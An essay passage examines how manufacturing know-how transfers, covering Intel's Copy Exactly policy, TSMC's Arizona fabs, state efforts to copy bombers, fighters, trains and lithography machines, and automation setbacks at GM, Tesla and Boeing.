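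A small test can find no significant difference even when one exists. Intel had reason to accept that risk, because the rack was sealed and supplied with filtered air. But the case shows how much even a cautious company relied on practices it had never tested, and how much work it took to make one of them explicit.

Under Copy Exactly, engineers at every Intel factory could still suggest improvements. Once the committees approved a change, all the factories introduced it together, so each site benefited from the others' ideas. Intel warned against using the policy while developing a new process, when engineers need freedom to experiment. Copy Exactly does little to help anyone build the first factory for a process, though it speeds up the second.

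### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had a harder move to make because its American staff came from a different working culture and most of its suppliers were across the Pacific. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes an earlier attempt, WaferTech, a factory that TSMC and three customers set up in Washington state in the 1990s. Operations took four years to settle down, and profit margins stayed 20 to 25 per cent below those in Taiwan. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said the dream had become a nightmare, and in 2022 he predicted that making chips in America would be "a very expensive exercise in futility".

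TSMC announced the Arizona project in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. From 2021 it sent about 600 new American employees to a factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, usually for one to two years. Rest of World, a news site that interviewed more than 20 current and former employees, found that the training often went badly. Most meetings and documents were in Chinese, and trainees were not allowed to put work material into Google's translation service. Some said they mainly watched, and one compared this to watching a mathematics teacher "do 500 practice problems on the chalkboard" and then failing the test because you never did any yourself.

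TSMC also sent experienced people to Arizona. In early 2024 about half of its 2,200 employees there had come from Taiwan, many to install equipment and prepare for production. According to one American engineer, managers tended to give the important jobs to the workers from Taiwan, which left the Americans with less practice.

In July 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025. It said it could not find enough skilled workers to get the plant ready, and its chairman suggested flying in technicians from Taiwan (Gordon, 2023, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*). Construction unions suspected that the company wanted cheaper foreign labour. TSMC later moved the second factory's start from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, according to Fortune (2024).

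The first factory did better than this suggests. It has produced chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese factories. If yields for a 1 cm² chip were, for instance, 94 per cent in Arizona and 90 per cent in Taiwan, the Arizona factory would have about 40 per cent fewer defects per square centimetre.

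But Patel and colleagues point out that the process had already been in volume production in Taiwan for more than two years, so the Arizona factory received a version engineers had already thoroughly refined. The Arizona factory also started mostly with chips of about 1 cm², while one of the Taiwanese factories was making Nvidia processors of almost 8 cm². For chips that different in size, the formula gives very different yields even if the factories are equally clean.

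One of the Arizona factory's worst setbacks involved its gas supply, which TSMC had not copied from Taiwan. TSMC runs its own gas plants in Taiwan, but in Arizona it relied on a contractor, Linde. In 2025 a failure at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the factory and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The factory's quarterly profit reportedly fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. This is only suggestive evidence for copying everything, because a gas plant run by TSMC might also have failed.

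By December 2026 the Arizona site was well established, with more than 3,500 employees. Its output for Apple alone was 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). On 4 December TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory at the site, GeekRadar reported in *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The site's second factory should begin volume production of more advanced, 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. That is about a year later than first planned, although TSMC had brought the date forward from 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

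### A barrier crossed with help

The first Arizona factory took about four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production. Missing know-how probably accounts for only part of that time, because permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. TSMC complained about a shortage of people to install equipment, and it brought in Taiwanese construction companies that had built its earlier factories. The clearest gap in local skill was therefore in building and equipping the plant. Once the machines were running, good yields came quickly.

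This fits the weak reading of the tacit-knowledge barrier, which treats it as a delay. The fast transfer required things TSMC already had, including the process, the original factories and more than a thousand engineers it could send. A company without these would face a different task, and the Arizona case doesn't show how long that would take. China's effort to build its own chip industry is a better test of that.

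The transfer is also unfinished. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers are nearing the end of three-year postings, and that few local people have the experience to replace them. If yields hold up after many of the engineers leave, most of their know-how will have passed to the American staff or into the equipment and procedures. If TSMC has to keep extending their postings, some of that know-how will not yet have been passed on.

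Arizona also remains behind Taiwan. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said it was already earning revenue from 2-nanometre chips, a generation ahead of those that Arizona's second factory will make. It also expected new overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first, and by three to four later. The Arizona operation had become profitable by then, so Chang was wrong that producing chips there would be futile, but right that it would cost more.

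### What machine learning can speed up

Chip factories are promising for machine learning because they record so much. Even in the 1990s, Fong could measure wasted furnace time from the logs of hundreds of batches at three factories, without timing the machines in person.

Factories can use such records to correct a machine's settings between batches. Suppose a furnace should grow a film 100 nanometres thick and normally adds 2 nanometres a minute, so the recipe lasts 50 minutes. If the last film measured 98 nanometres, the actual rate was 1.96 nanometres a minute. To avoid overcorrecting, a controller might average the old and new rates to get 1.98 and run the next batch for about 50.5 minutes. Chip factories have used simple corrections like this for decades. A machine-learning model can use many more measurements and adjust gas flow, temperature and time together.

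A model can also estimate the thickness of a film from the furnace's sensors before anyone measures it, which engineers call virtual metrology. This would have made the choice between speed and safety that Fong described easier. The factory could start the next batch at once if the sensor readings looked normal, and wait for a measurement if they did not. The gain would depend on how often the model missed a fault, because each miss could ruin a second batch.

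This kind of control conflicts with Copy Exactly. During a transfer, Intel banned adjustments that made a result look right without removing the cause of the difference. A model that keeps correcting a furnace could hide a leaking valve until the leak damaged something else. Engineers would need to see what the model had been correcting, and it would be safest to let it work freely only after the two factories matched.

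Language models could help with Intel's paperwork too. When Fong did his research, staff could not search old reports online and got copies from colleagues who happened to have kept them. He thought someone might already have done the dust experiment, in which case finding the report would have saved a week. But the quality of the records limits what software can do. Five former American employees told Rest of World that TSMC engineers sometimes falsified or selected data to please managers or customers. A model trained on such data would learn false patterns, and the errors might not be obvious.

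Much of the waiting would also remain even with better analysis. The furnace recipes in Fong's study ran for several hours, and Intel's trials of a process change on production wafers usually lasted about 30 days. If a wafer takes ten weeks to get through the factory, a team that needs finished chips before choosing its next experiment can complete only five rounds a year. The team can try many settings at once on different wafers, and test structures give some answers earlier. A faster thinker could make better use of both, but some faults would show up only in the finished chips.

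In July 2026 TSMC reported a yield of nearly 90 per cent on a test memory chip made with A14, its next major process, but it does not plan volume production until 2028. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said there are no shortcuts to developing such a process, building the factories and raising output, which together now take five to seven years.

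## How fast states have caught up in industry

TSMC could send its own engineers to Arizona because it owned the factories there and in Taiwan. A state that copies a foreign industry often has to work without the owner's help, though it may have samples, stolen drawings, hired experts and a lot of money. Its progress is therefore a good test of whether missing know-how blocks outsiders or only delays them.

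Two dates matter in each case, when the state first made a working product and when it caught up with the leader. The figures below are rough because leaders keep improving, which makes the second date hard to fix, and because most programmes grew out of earlier ones.

### The Soviet copy of an American bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. In June 1945 Stalin gave the designer Andrei Tupolev two years to copy the aircraft. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart to measure and draw its components, used another for test flights and kept the third intact for reference.

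The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its copy of the American atomic bomb. Soviet factories built 847 of them. Even a faithful copy needed a lot of engineering. American sheet metal came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so the engineers had to choose new thicknesses throughout the aircraft and recheck its strength and weight. The Tu-4 was less than 1 per cent heavier than the original.

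Nobody on the project had worked on the B-29, but the Soviet industry had learned from American companies before. In the late 1930s Soviet engineers had spent time at Douglas to prepare to build the DC-3 airliner under licence. They also didn't need to copy the B-29's engine, because they had a similar one descended from an American engine that Soviet factories had built under licence. The Soviet engineers therefore learned a lot from the three bombers with most of the skills already in place, and people without those skills might have learned much less.

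The Tu-4 also shows that a state can catch up and then fall behind again. By 1949 the B-29 had been in service for five years, and the United States was already testing jet bombers.

### Paying for lessons

South Korea and China caught up quickly in industries where foreign companies agreed to teach them. The economist Alice Amsden described South Korea as industrialising through learning, because its companies borrowed and improved technology that others had invented. The country's state steelmaker, for example, relied on Japanese companies to design its first mill and train its staff.

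Samsung's entry into memory chips was even faster, though the company already had several years' experience making simpler chips. In 1983 it decided to make a 64-kilobit chip, which American and Japanese companies were already selling. It licensed a design from the American company Micron, recruited Korean engineers who had worked in the United States, and had a working chip by the end of the year. By 1992 it was the world's largest maker of this type of memory and had developed one of the first 64-megabit chips.

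China had tried to develop its own high-speed trains before 2004, and one reached 321 km/h in tests but was unreliable. China then ordered trains from Kawasaki, Alstom, Bombardier and later Siemens, on condition that the companies share their technology. Kawasaki delivered a few complete trains, then kits for assembly in China, and Chinese workers built the rest. The trains entered service in 2007, three years after the first contracts. A faster family of trains built to Chinese standards followed in 2017. The network's rapid growth contributed to a crash near Wenzhou in 2011, when two trains collided after a signalling failure, killing 40 people.

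The foreign companies had good reasons to help, because Micron needed money and the train makers wanted orders from what would become the world's largest market. These two cases show how quickly companies can pass on know-how when they are paid to. They are weaker evidence of how quickly others can copy it against the owner's wishes.

### Whether weapons have become harder to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying another state's best weapons used to be fairly easy and no longer is. It compares Germany's response to the British battleship Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

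Britain commissioned the Dreadnought in 1906, and it made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though the country had only slightly more than a decade of experience building warships and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shots hit, compared with 2.3 per cent of German ones.

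China began work on the J-20 stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters, and it obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. The J-20 entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judged that after twenty years of work it was still inferior to the F-22.

They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Among n components, the number of pairs that could interfere with each other is

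n(n − 1)/2

so a thousand times as many components means about a million times as many pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do, largely by building and testing. What they learn stays with them and is spread across a large organization. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American fighter, so a rival who recruited one of them would get only a fragment.

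Modern weapons also leave less room for error. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out less than an eighth of an inch were enough to make it visible to radar. The Soviet Union learned from spies how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the 1980s it bought suitable machines from Japan's Toshiba, which suggests that in this case it had mainly lacked equipment.

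The comparison between Germany and China is imperfect. Germany already had Krupp, whose armour plate was better than Britain's, while China started from Soviet aircraft designs of the 1950s and 1960s. China had far less experience than the United States, yet it took no longer to develop the J-20 than the United States took to develop the F-22, which was about twenty years. Gilli and Gilli say that copying saved China only 14 to 20 per cent of the cost of each aircraft, but their own figures of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22 imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent.

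Their best evidence may be a 2017 US Air Force study of what it would cost to resume production of the F-22, six years after it stopped. The Air Force estimated $10 billion, about a quarter of the cost of buying 194 more F-22s. This is consistent with the aircraft restarts that Birkler studied, which were much cheaper than starting afresh but still costly.

Gilli and Gilli thought that artificial intelligence could complement human intuition in weapons design but not replace it. That looks doubtful now that AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Their F/A-18 fighter example has held up better. Computer models failed to predict a problem with the aircraft, and its makers had to solve it through extensive ground and flight tests.

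### Thirty hours between overhauls

China had more trouble with engines than with any other part of its fighters. Very few countries have learned to make jet engines without foreign help. According to CSIS's *Powering Proliferation*, the United States got the technology from Britain, and the Soviet Union captured it from Germany. INSS's *Buy, Build, or Steal* describes how China's aviation industry began in the 1950s by building Soviet aircraft with Soviet help. After the two countries fell out in 1960, China lost access to new designs and used reverse engineering to fill gaps in the documents it had.

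China gained access to a Rolls-Royce turbofan, the type of jet engine used in modern fighters, in the 1970s. In the mid-1980s it began developing its own turbofan, the WS-10, which came into regular use only around 2010. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for those in the Russian fighter that China was copying. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. The more advanced engine it intended for the J-20 fighter exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later Chinese engineers had reportedly still not found the main cause of the engine's problems.

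A fighter engine is hard to copy because its turbine blades spin at high speed in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. An error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. An engineer can measure the shape of a captured blade, but the measurements do not show how the makers grew its crystals or which blades they rejected.

Reliability also takes a long time to prove. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine, as The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes. Suppose engineers wanted to be 95 per cent sure, from flights alone, that the chance of failure on each flight was below that level. The number of flights they would need without a single failure is

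n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

They can learn much of this more cheaply from component tests and calculations, but some faults appear only after an engine has run for a long time, and a modified engine has to go through at least part of the testing again.

*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission in 2014, said that manufacturing no longer prevented China from producing modern weapons and that foreign investment had brought in the skills. This seems to have been too optimistic for the most demanding parts, since *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) still treated engines as the J-20 fighter's main weakness.

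China built a large fleet of J-20 fighters while its engines were still worse than the leader's. National Security Journal, a commentary site, puts the number in service at more than 300, and *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* (McCabe, 2026) describes far more capable Chinese air and space systems than before. A country that copies technology can therefore gain a lot of physical power before it fully catches up.

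### What Japan learned from books

Documents seem to have done little to speed up China's development of engines, but they may have transformed Japanese industry in the late nineteenth century. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages for technical books. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

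Japanese readers were not much better off, partly because Japanese had no words for much of the new machinery. Government translators coined them from Chinese characters, so "telegraph" became *denshin* ("electric message"), and large dictionaries standardized the terms. Translators had put eight Western technical books into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, and the total reached 608 by 1900. At least 74 per cent of the identified technical translators from 1870 to 1885 worked for the government.

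Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, then rose to about 60 per cent by 1896. To test whether the books had contributed, the researchers estimated how much each industry stood to gain from British technology. They compared the words in the industry's English-language manuals with those in British patents from 1780 to 1852, using a standard measure called cosine similarity:

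similarity = (a·b)/(|a||b|)

Here a and b are lists of how often each word appears in the two sets of texts. The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words. Textile manuals had a lot in common with the patents, while charcoal manuals had little.

Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster, and their productivity 1.2 points faster. The link appeared only after about 1890, once the books existed. A weaker link also appeared in places that used one of the four main European languages, but on average not elsewhere.

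The timing counts against trade, reform and foreign experts as rival explanations for the growth. Japan opened to trade in 1858, and by 1875 it had made most of its major reforms and reached its peak in hiring foreign experts. But the people those experts trained may have needed another decade to become good managers. The industries closest to British patents were also the ones for which Japan could buy complete British machines. Some of the growth the study links to books may therefore have come from imported machines and accumulated practice.

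Juhász and colleagues call access to technical knowledge necessary but not sufficient. Their example is a master spinner, who cannot describe every hand movement in words. The adviser who set up Japan's first modern cotton mill needed eleven years to do it, including a year spent having a single English book translated into Dutch so that he could read it. By 1910, Japanese mills produced almost as much per unit of capital as British ones.

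The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Gilli and Gilli accept that people could write down most of the know-how of that period, but say this changed as technology became more complex. They seem to underestimate how hard it was to use foreign knowledge even then, because their early examples are countries that already had engineers and a modern technical vocabulary. Language is now a much smaller obstacle, because AI can translate a manual in minutes. But the Japanese manuals mostly explained how to run machines that someone else had made, while China, after years of buying chip-making machines, now has to learn to make them.

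### China's chip-making machines

A lithography machine prints the pattern of a chip onto a wafer with light. Most use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. According to TrendForce (2025), the light source, optics, mask and vacuum system each took around ten years to develop. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. It has never sold one to a customer in China, and export controls forbid such sales.

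Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine came from a government programme that was then about six years old and involved thousands of engineers. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. It produced EUV light but no working chips.

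The team included former ASML engineers, some recently retired, whom China had attracted with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). People close to the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. About 100 recent graduates also took apart and reassembled lithography components, each at a desk with its own camera. The cameras may have recorded details that a written procedure would leave out.

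Former ASML staff could not supply everything, because ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Optics were the main reason the prototype lagged behind. A simple calculation shows how demanding they are. Suppose the light bounces off 11 surfaces on its way to the wafer, and each reflects 70 per cent of it. The share that arrives is

0.70¹¹ ≈ 2.0%

If each surface reflects 65 per cent instead, only 0.9 per cent arrives, so a small shortfall in each mirror more than halves the light that arrives. The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth, and Zeiss takes months to make them.

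Secrecy probably slowed the work too. Recruits used false names, and Huawei, the electronics company coordinating much of the effort, kept its teams isolated from one another. Similar secrecy hampered the Soviet biological weapons programme. The prototype also relied on parts salvaged from old ASML machines and on restricted components from Japan, so it did not show that Chinese suppliers could make everything it needed.

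In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex demonstrated a separate EUV light source that produced just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's first machines for mass production used about 250 watts. With the same optics, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer. The company said that 90 per cent of the components were Chinese and that it would need three to five years to bring the source to market.

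Forecasts for a complete Chinese EUV machine vary widely, partly because they concern different achievements. The government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The bank UBS doubts that China will develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also doubt that it will have a commercially viable one by then. China could make a few chips in 2030 and still have no commercially viable machine in 2036. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but chips made with its machines did not reach the market until 2019. UBS compares China's current abilities with ASML's in about 2004. At ASML's pace, that would mean mass production around 2041, though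 China should need less time because it is copying a technology already known to work.

China has gone further with immersion DUV, which puts water between the lens and the wafer to print finer details. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) recounts news reports from a month later that a Shanghai company had begun making the machines for Chinese chipmakers. The forecast may have been too pessimistic, but five machines in a year is hardly commercial scale. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares that figure with ASML's 130. About 20 of the Chinese machines are planned for 2027.

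In November, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which has worked on lithography since 2002, said that over 90 per cent of the key components in its chipmaking machines were Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). A high share of local parts does not prove that a machine prints reliably. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist, told Jo that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier but that he had not yet heard of it being used in mass production.

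### Years or decades

The table gives approximate times from the start of each effort. Parity means roughly matching the product the copier was aiming at, except for Samsung, where it means catching up with the leaders of the day.

| Case | Start | What the copier had | Years to a working product | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cotton mills | 1850s | Foreign machines and advisers, later translated books | 11 | About 50 |
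| German battleships | 1906 | Shipyards, advanced steelmaking | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Soviet Tu-4 | 1945 | Three B-29s, a suitable engine | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese fighter turbofans | Mid-1980s | Foreign engines, some foreign training | Over 20 | Not reached by 2019 |
| Samsung memory chips | 1983 | A licensed design, engineers trained abroad | Under 1 | 9 |
| Chinese J-20 fighter | Late 1990s | Stolen designs, parts of a stealth aircraft | About 20 | Not reached by 2019 |
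| Chinese high-speed trains | 2004 | Licensed designs, sample trains, training | 3 | About 13 |
| Chinese EUV machines | About 2019 | Old parts, former ASML engineers | 6 to produce light; no chips reported by late 2026 | Not reached |

None of the efforts stopped permanently, which favours the weak reading of the barrier. But these are famous cases, and a list of abandoned programmes might look much worse.

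The best predictor of whether catching up takes years or decades seems to be how tight the product's tolerances are. The Tu-4 could carry a little extra weight and still fly well, while small flaws in a turbine blade or an EUV mirror can ruin the whole machine. Tight tolerances also require more rounds of testing, each of which can take months.

The supplier base matters because the final manufacturer often lacks the know-how that is hardest to acquire. Germany could get armour from Krupp, and the Soviet Union already had an engine for its bomber. China has no equivalent of Zeiss and could not create one by hiring a single person.

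Samsung and the Chinese railways each had a working product within three years, helped by people who had done the work before. Soviet engineers were able to copy the B-29 without such help because it was close to what they already knew how to build. Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27 from imported parts, but this did not teach them to make its engines. Experienced people save the most time when they have done the job that the copier finds hardest.

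## Factories that automated too much

A company that replaces its workers with machines also has to copy what those workers know how to do. It starts in a much better position than a state copying a foreign jet engine, because it owns the factory and employs the people who do the work. General Motors in the 1980s, Boeing in 2015 and Tesla in 2017 had this advantage, yet all three later removed some of their new automation.

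### Robots at Hamtramck

In the early 1980s Japanese companies were selling Americans small, reliable cars that cost less to make than GM's. Roger Smith, who became GM's chairman in 1981, thought robots could close the gap. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, from the Tuck School of Business, puts the cost of his programme at $40–45 billion. Robots were only part of this, because GM's finance chief used the $45 billion figure for all the company's spending on its car business since 1980. He pointed out that the $34.7 billion GM planned to spend from 1986 to 1989 would have been enough to buy Toyota and Nissan.

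The showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985. It would eventually have 260 robots and 4,500 workers and make 60 luxury cars an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* recounts what the car analyst Maryann Keller saw there. Robots that were meant to spray-paint the cars painted each other, and computers sent wrong instructions, so body parts went onto the wrong cars. The line stopped for hours while technicians looked for software faults. According to a student project at the University of Texas at Austin, which cites a 1991 press report, the monitoring computers produced more data than the workers had time to read, and after a year the plant was running at half its capacity.

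The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported in late 1986 that two of GM's newest automated plants employed more people and were less productive than many of its American rivals' older factories. GM had planned to build its next family cars on robot carriers that moved between separate work stations, but it could not get the system working in time and went back to an ordinary assembly line.

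### The plant that did better with less

GM's most productive plant in the United States, which also had the best quality, used relatively little new technology. This was NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California. Adler (1992) studied it in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’* by interviewing its managers and workers. GM had closed its own Fremont plant, one of its worst, in 1982. Toyota took over the site and reopened it in 1984, using methods copied from its Takaoka plant in Japan. About 85 per cent of NUMMI's workers had worked at the old plant.

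John Krafcik, a former NUMMI engineer, compared the hours of labour needed to build each car. The old Fremont plant needed 43.1 hours in 1978, while in 1986 NUMMI needed 20.8 and Takaoka 18.0. NUMMI's car was smaller and easier to build, which explains some of the difference. But after Krafcik adjusted for size, options and the amount of automated welding, NUMMI still needed only 19.6 hours, compared with 30.8 at a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. Fear of losing their jobs again may also have made the workers more cooperative. The head of the union's bargaining committee replied that many other plants had closed without improving in this way, because their managers had not changed their approach.

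NUMMI put more of its know-how into writing than the old plant, GM-Fremont, had. At GM-Fremont, 82 industrial engineers decided how workers should do each job. NUMMI had no such engineers, so teams of workers wrote the instructions themselves, specifying each movement and its timing, and revised them when somebody found a better way. People who do a job every day can probably describe its small difficulties better than an engineer who watches them, so a company that wanted to automate the work could have learned more from NUMMI's instructions than from GM-Fremont's.

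### Automation and organization in 62 plants

One successful factory is not enough to show whether GM's mistake was automation itself or how the company used it. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, compared 62 plants worldwide that made ordinary cars. They called a plant lean if it kept few spare parts and little space for repairs, and trained its workers to find and solve problems. Mass-production plants gave workers narrower jobs and kept large stocks in case something went wrong. The table shows average labour hours per car and defects per 100 cars. Plants count as more automated if machines did more than the average share of production steps, about 24 per cent.

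| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 41 hours, 104 defects | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automated | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

More automated plants did better on both productivity and quality, so the figures don't support a general case against robots. Some of the saving in hours is true by definition, because a step done by a machine needs no direct labour. Among plants that were already fairly productive, though, the best were barely more automated than the others. The six best plants automated 36 per cent of their steps, compared with 32 per cent at six others with high productivity but poor quality. On an index of lean organization that runs up to 100, the first group scored 82 and the second 35.

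These figures come from a single period, and companies that manage people well may also be better at choosing machines. But MacDuffie and Krafcik offer a plausible explanation. Every machine has quirks, and complicated machines have more. In a mass-production plant, outside specialists usually install a machine and get it working, then take what they have learned to their next customer. Lean plants often give this job to the workers who will run the machine. Automation thus replaces some tacit knowledge but also creates new knowledge of this kind, which a plant can lose as soon as the installers leave.

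Managers seem to have learned the lean approach best by seeing it in practice. MacDuffie and Krafcik found that a growing number of American-owned plants had adopted it, helped by the Japanese-run plants nearby, while almost no European ones had. Even GM, which had its own managers inside NUMMI, took years to apply what they learned there to its other plants.

### Tesla's Model 3

The Model 3 was the first car that Tesla tried to make in very large numbers. In the summer of 2017, Tesla (2017) told shareholders that it would make 5,000 a week by the end of the year and 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. In its next quarterly letter, Tesla (2017) moved the first target to late March 2018. It missed that date too. Tesla (2018) reported a best week of 2,270 cars in April, and its first-quarter output of 9,766 averaged only about 750 a week.

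In the same letter, Tesla admitted that it had added "too much automation too quickly". For months the main bottleneck was the battery module line, and Tesla got past it partly by adding semi-automated lines. It also brought back some manual work in two steps of final assembly and in the system that moved parts around the factory. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told CBS that the company had removed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" because it didn't work, according to BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. On 13 April he wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated," as Fortune (2018) reported.

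Musk later gave the example of fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. According to Entrepreneur, he described the mats as "basically fluff" and called Tesla's attempt to automate placing and gluing them "ironically foolish". A person can pick up a soft mat without thinking, but a robot has to cope with a mat that bends differently each time, and no drawing of the battery pack shows how it will bend.

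The main assembly line relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars. Tesla (2018) said the lifters were often out of service and stood so close together that the line was much harder to speed up than expected. The company quickly built a second line, laid out like the lines for its older models. Fortune (2019) reported that this line was in a tent outside the factory and that people did more of the work by hand. Tesla reached 5,000 Model 3s a week around the end of June 2018, six months late.

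By Tesla's account, cars from the two lines cost about the same to make and were of similar quality. Final assembly made up only about 3 per cent of the cost of a Model 3, excluding components, so even perfect automation could have saved very little there, while every week of delay meant thousands fewer cars. But the automated line was improving, and Tesla expected it to reach 5,000 cars a week by itself very soon. The problem was more that Tesla had allowed too little time than that the task was impossible.

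### Boeing's fuselage robots

Boeing's case involved a single operation, fastening together the metal panels of the 777 airliner's fuselage, which mechanics had done with handheld tools. In 2015 Boeing brought in robots that worked in pairs to drill the holes and install about 50,000 fasteners in each aircraft. Market Realist's *Boeing Drops Robotic Assembly for 777 Fuselage* (2019), citing Bloomberg, reports that Boeing had trouble synchronizing the robots inside the fuselage with those outside and had to pay mechanics to correct the robots' errors.

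After four years Boeing removed the robots from the front and rear sections of the fuselage but kept them for the middle section. In the front and rear sections, a simpler machine now drills the holes automatically, running along a flexible track that mechanics attach to the fuselage, and mechanics put in the fasteners by hand. Claims Journal (2019) reported that Boeing had already refined this method on another airliner, the 787. Boeing says in its *777 Quality Information* that the new method gives better quality, breaks down less and needs less handwork than the robots did. The company has an interest in defending its production methods, but the claim about handwork is believable if mechanics had been spending much of their time on repairs.

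### How a small fault stops a factory

Tacit knowledge can cause this kind of failure when workers deal with small differences between parts without recording them. If a door seal is a little stiff, the worker pushes harder, and if a bracket is bent, she takes another from the box. The official procedure only tells her to fit the seal or the bracket. An engineer then designs a machine from the procedure and the drawings, which describe parts as they should be. When a stiff seal arrives, the machine jams and everything connected to it stops.

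The last step does the most damage. Suppose a line has n machines, with no stock of half-finished cars between them, and any one of them can stop the whole line. If each machine works for a share a of the time and they fail independently, the line runs for a share

A = aⁿ

Suppose a line needs all of its 100 machines running, and each jams once every 1,000 minutes of running and takes ten minutes to clear. Each machine is available 99 per cent of the time, but the line runs only 37 per cent of the time. If somebody can clear each jam in one minute, the line runs 90 per cent of the time. Lean plants also keep little stock between steps, so they depend on workers who can fix faults quickly. A company that automates a line and dismisses the people who know its faults loses the skill it most needs.

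The accounts of GM, Tesla and Boeing don't include any specific correction that workers used to make and the machine's designers missed. Robots that paint each other have faulty software, and keeping two robots in step is a difficult control problem regardless of what the mechanics know. So missing know-how probably explains only part of what went wrong. The best direct evidence that it played a role comes from Hamtramck's recovery. In 1989 the plant set up an area where assembly workers could examine new models before production. Their first look at the new Cadillac Seville and Eldorado led to almost 300 changes. The workers evidently knew things that the designers did not and could explain them once they had the car in front of them, so this was relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense.

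An AI system designing a production line from documents would lack the same knowledge that GM's engineers lacked. It could learn some of it as the Hamtramck plant did, by showing workers the parts and asking. Current systems can also find software faults much faster than technicians could in 1985, but the bent brackets would still turn up only when the line ran.

### More robots, later

Hamtramck improved at first by removing machines. Its manager said that taking out the unproved and misapplied technology helped, though he gave more credit to involving the employees. Between 1986 and 1991, faults per car fell by 73 per cent and productivity rose by 65 per cent.

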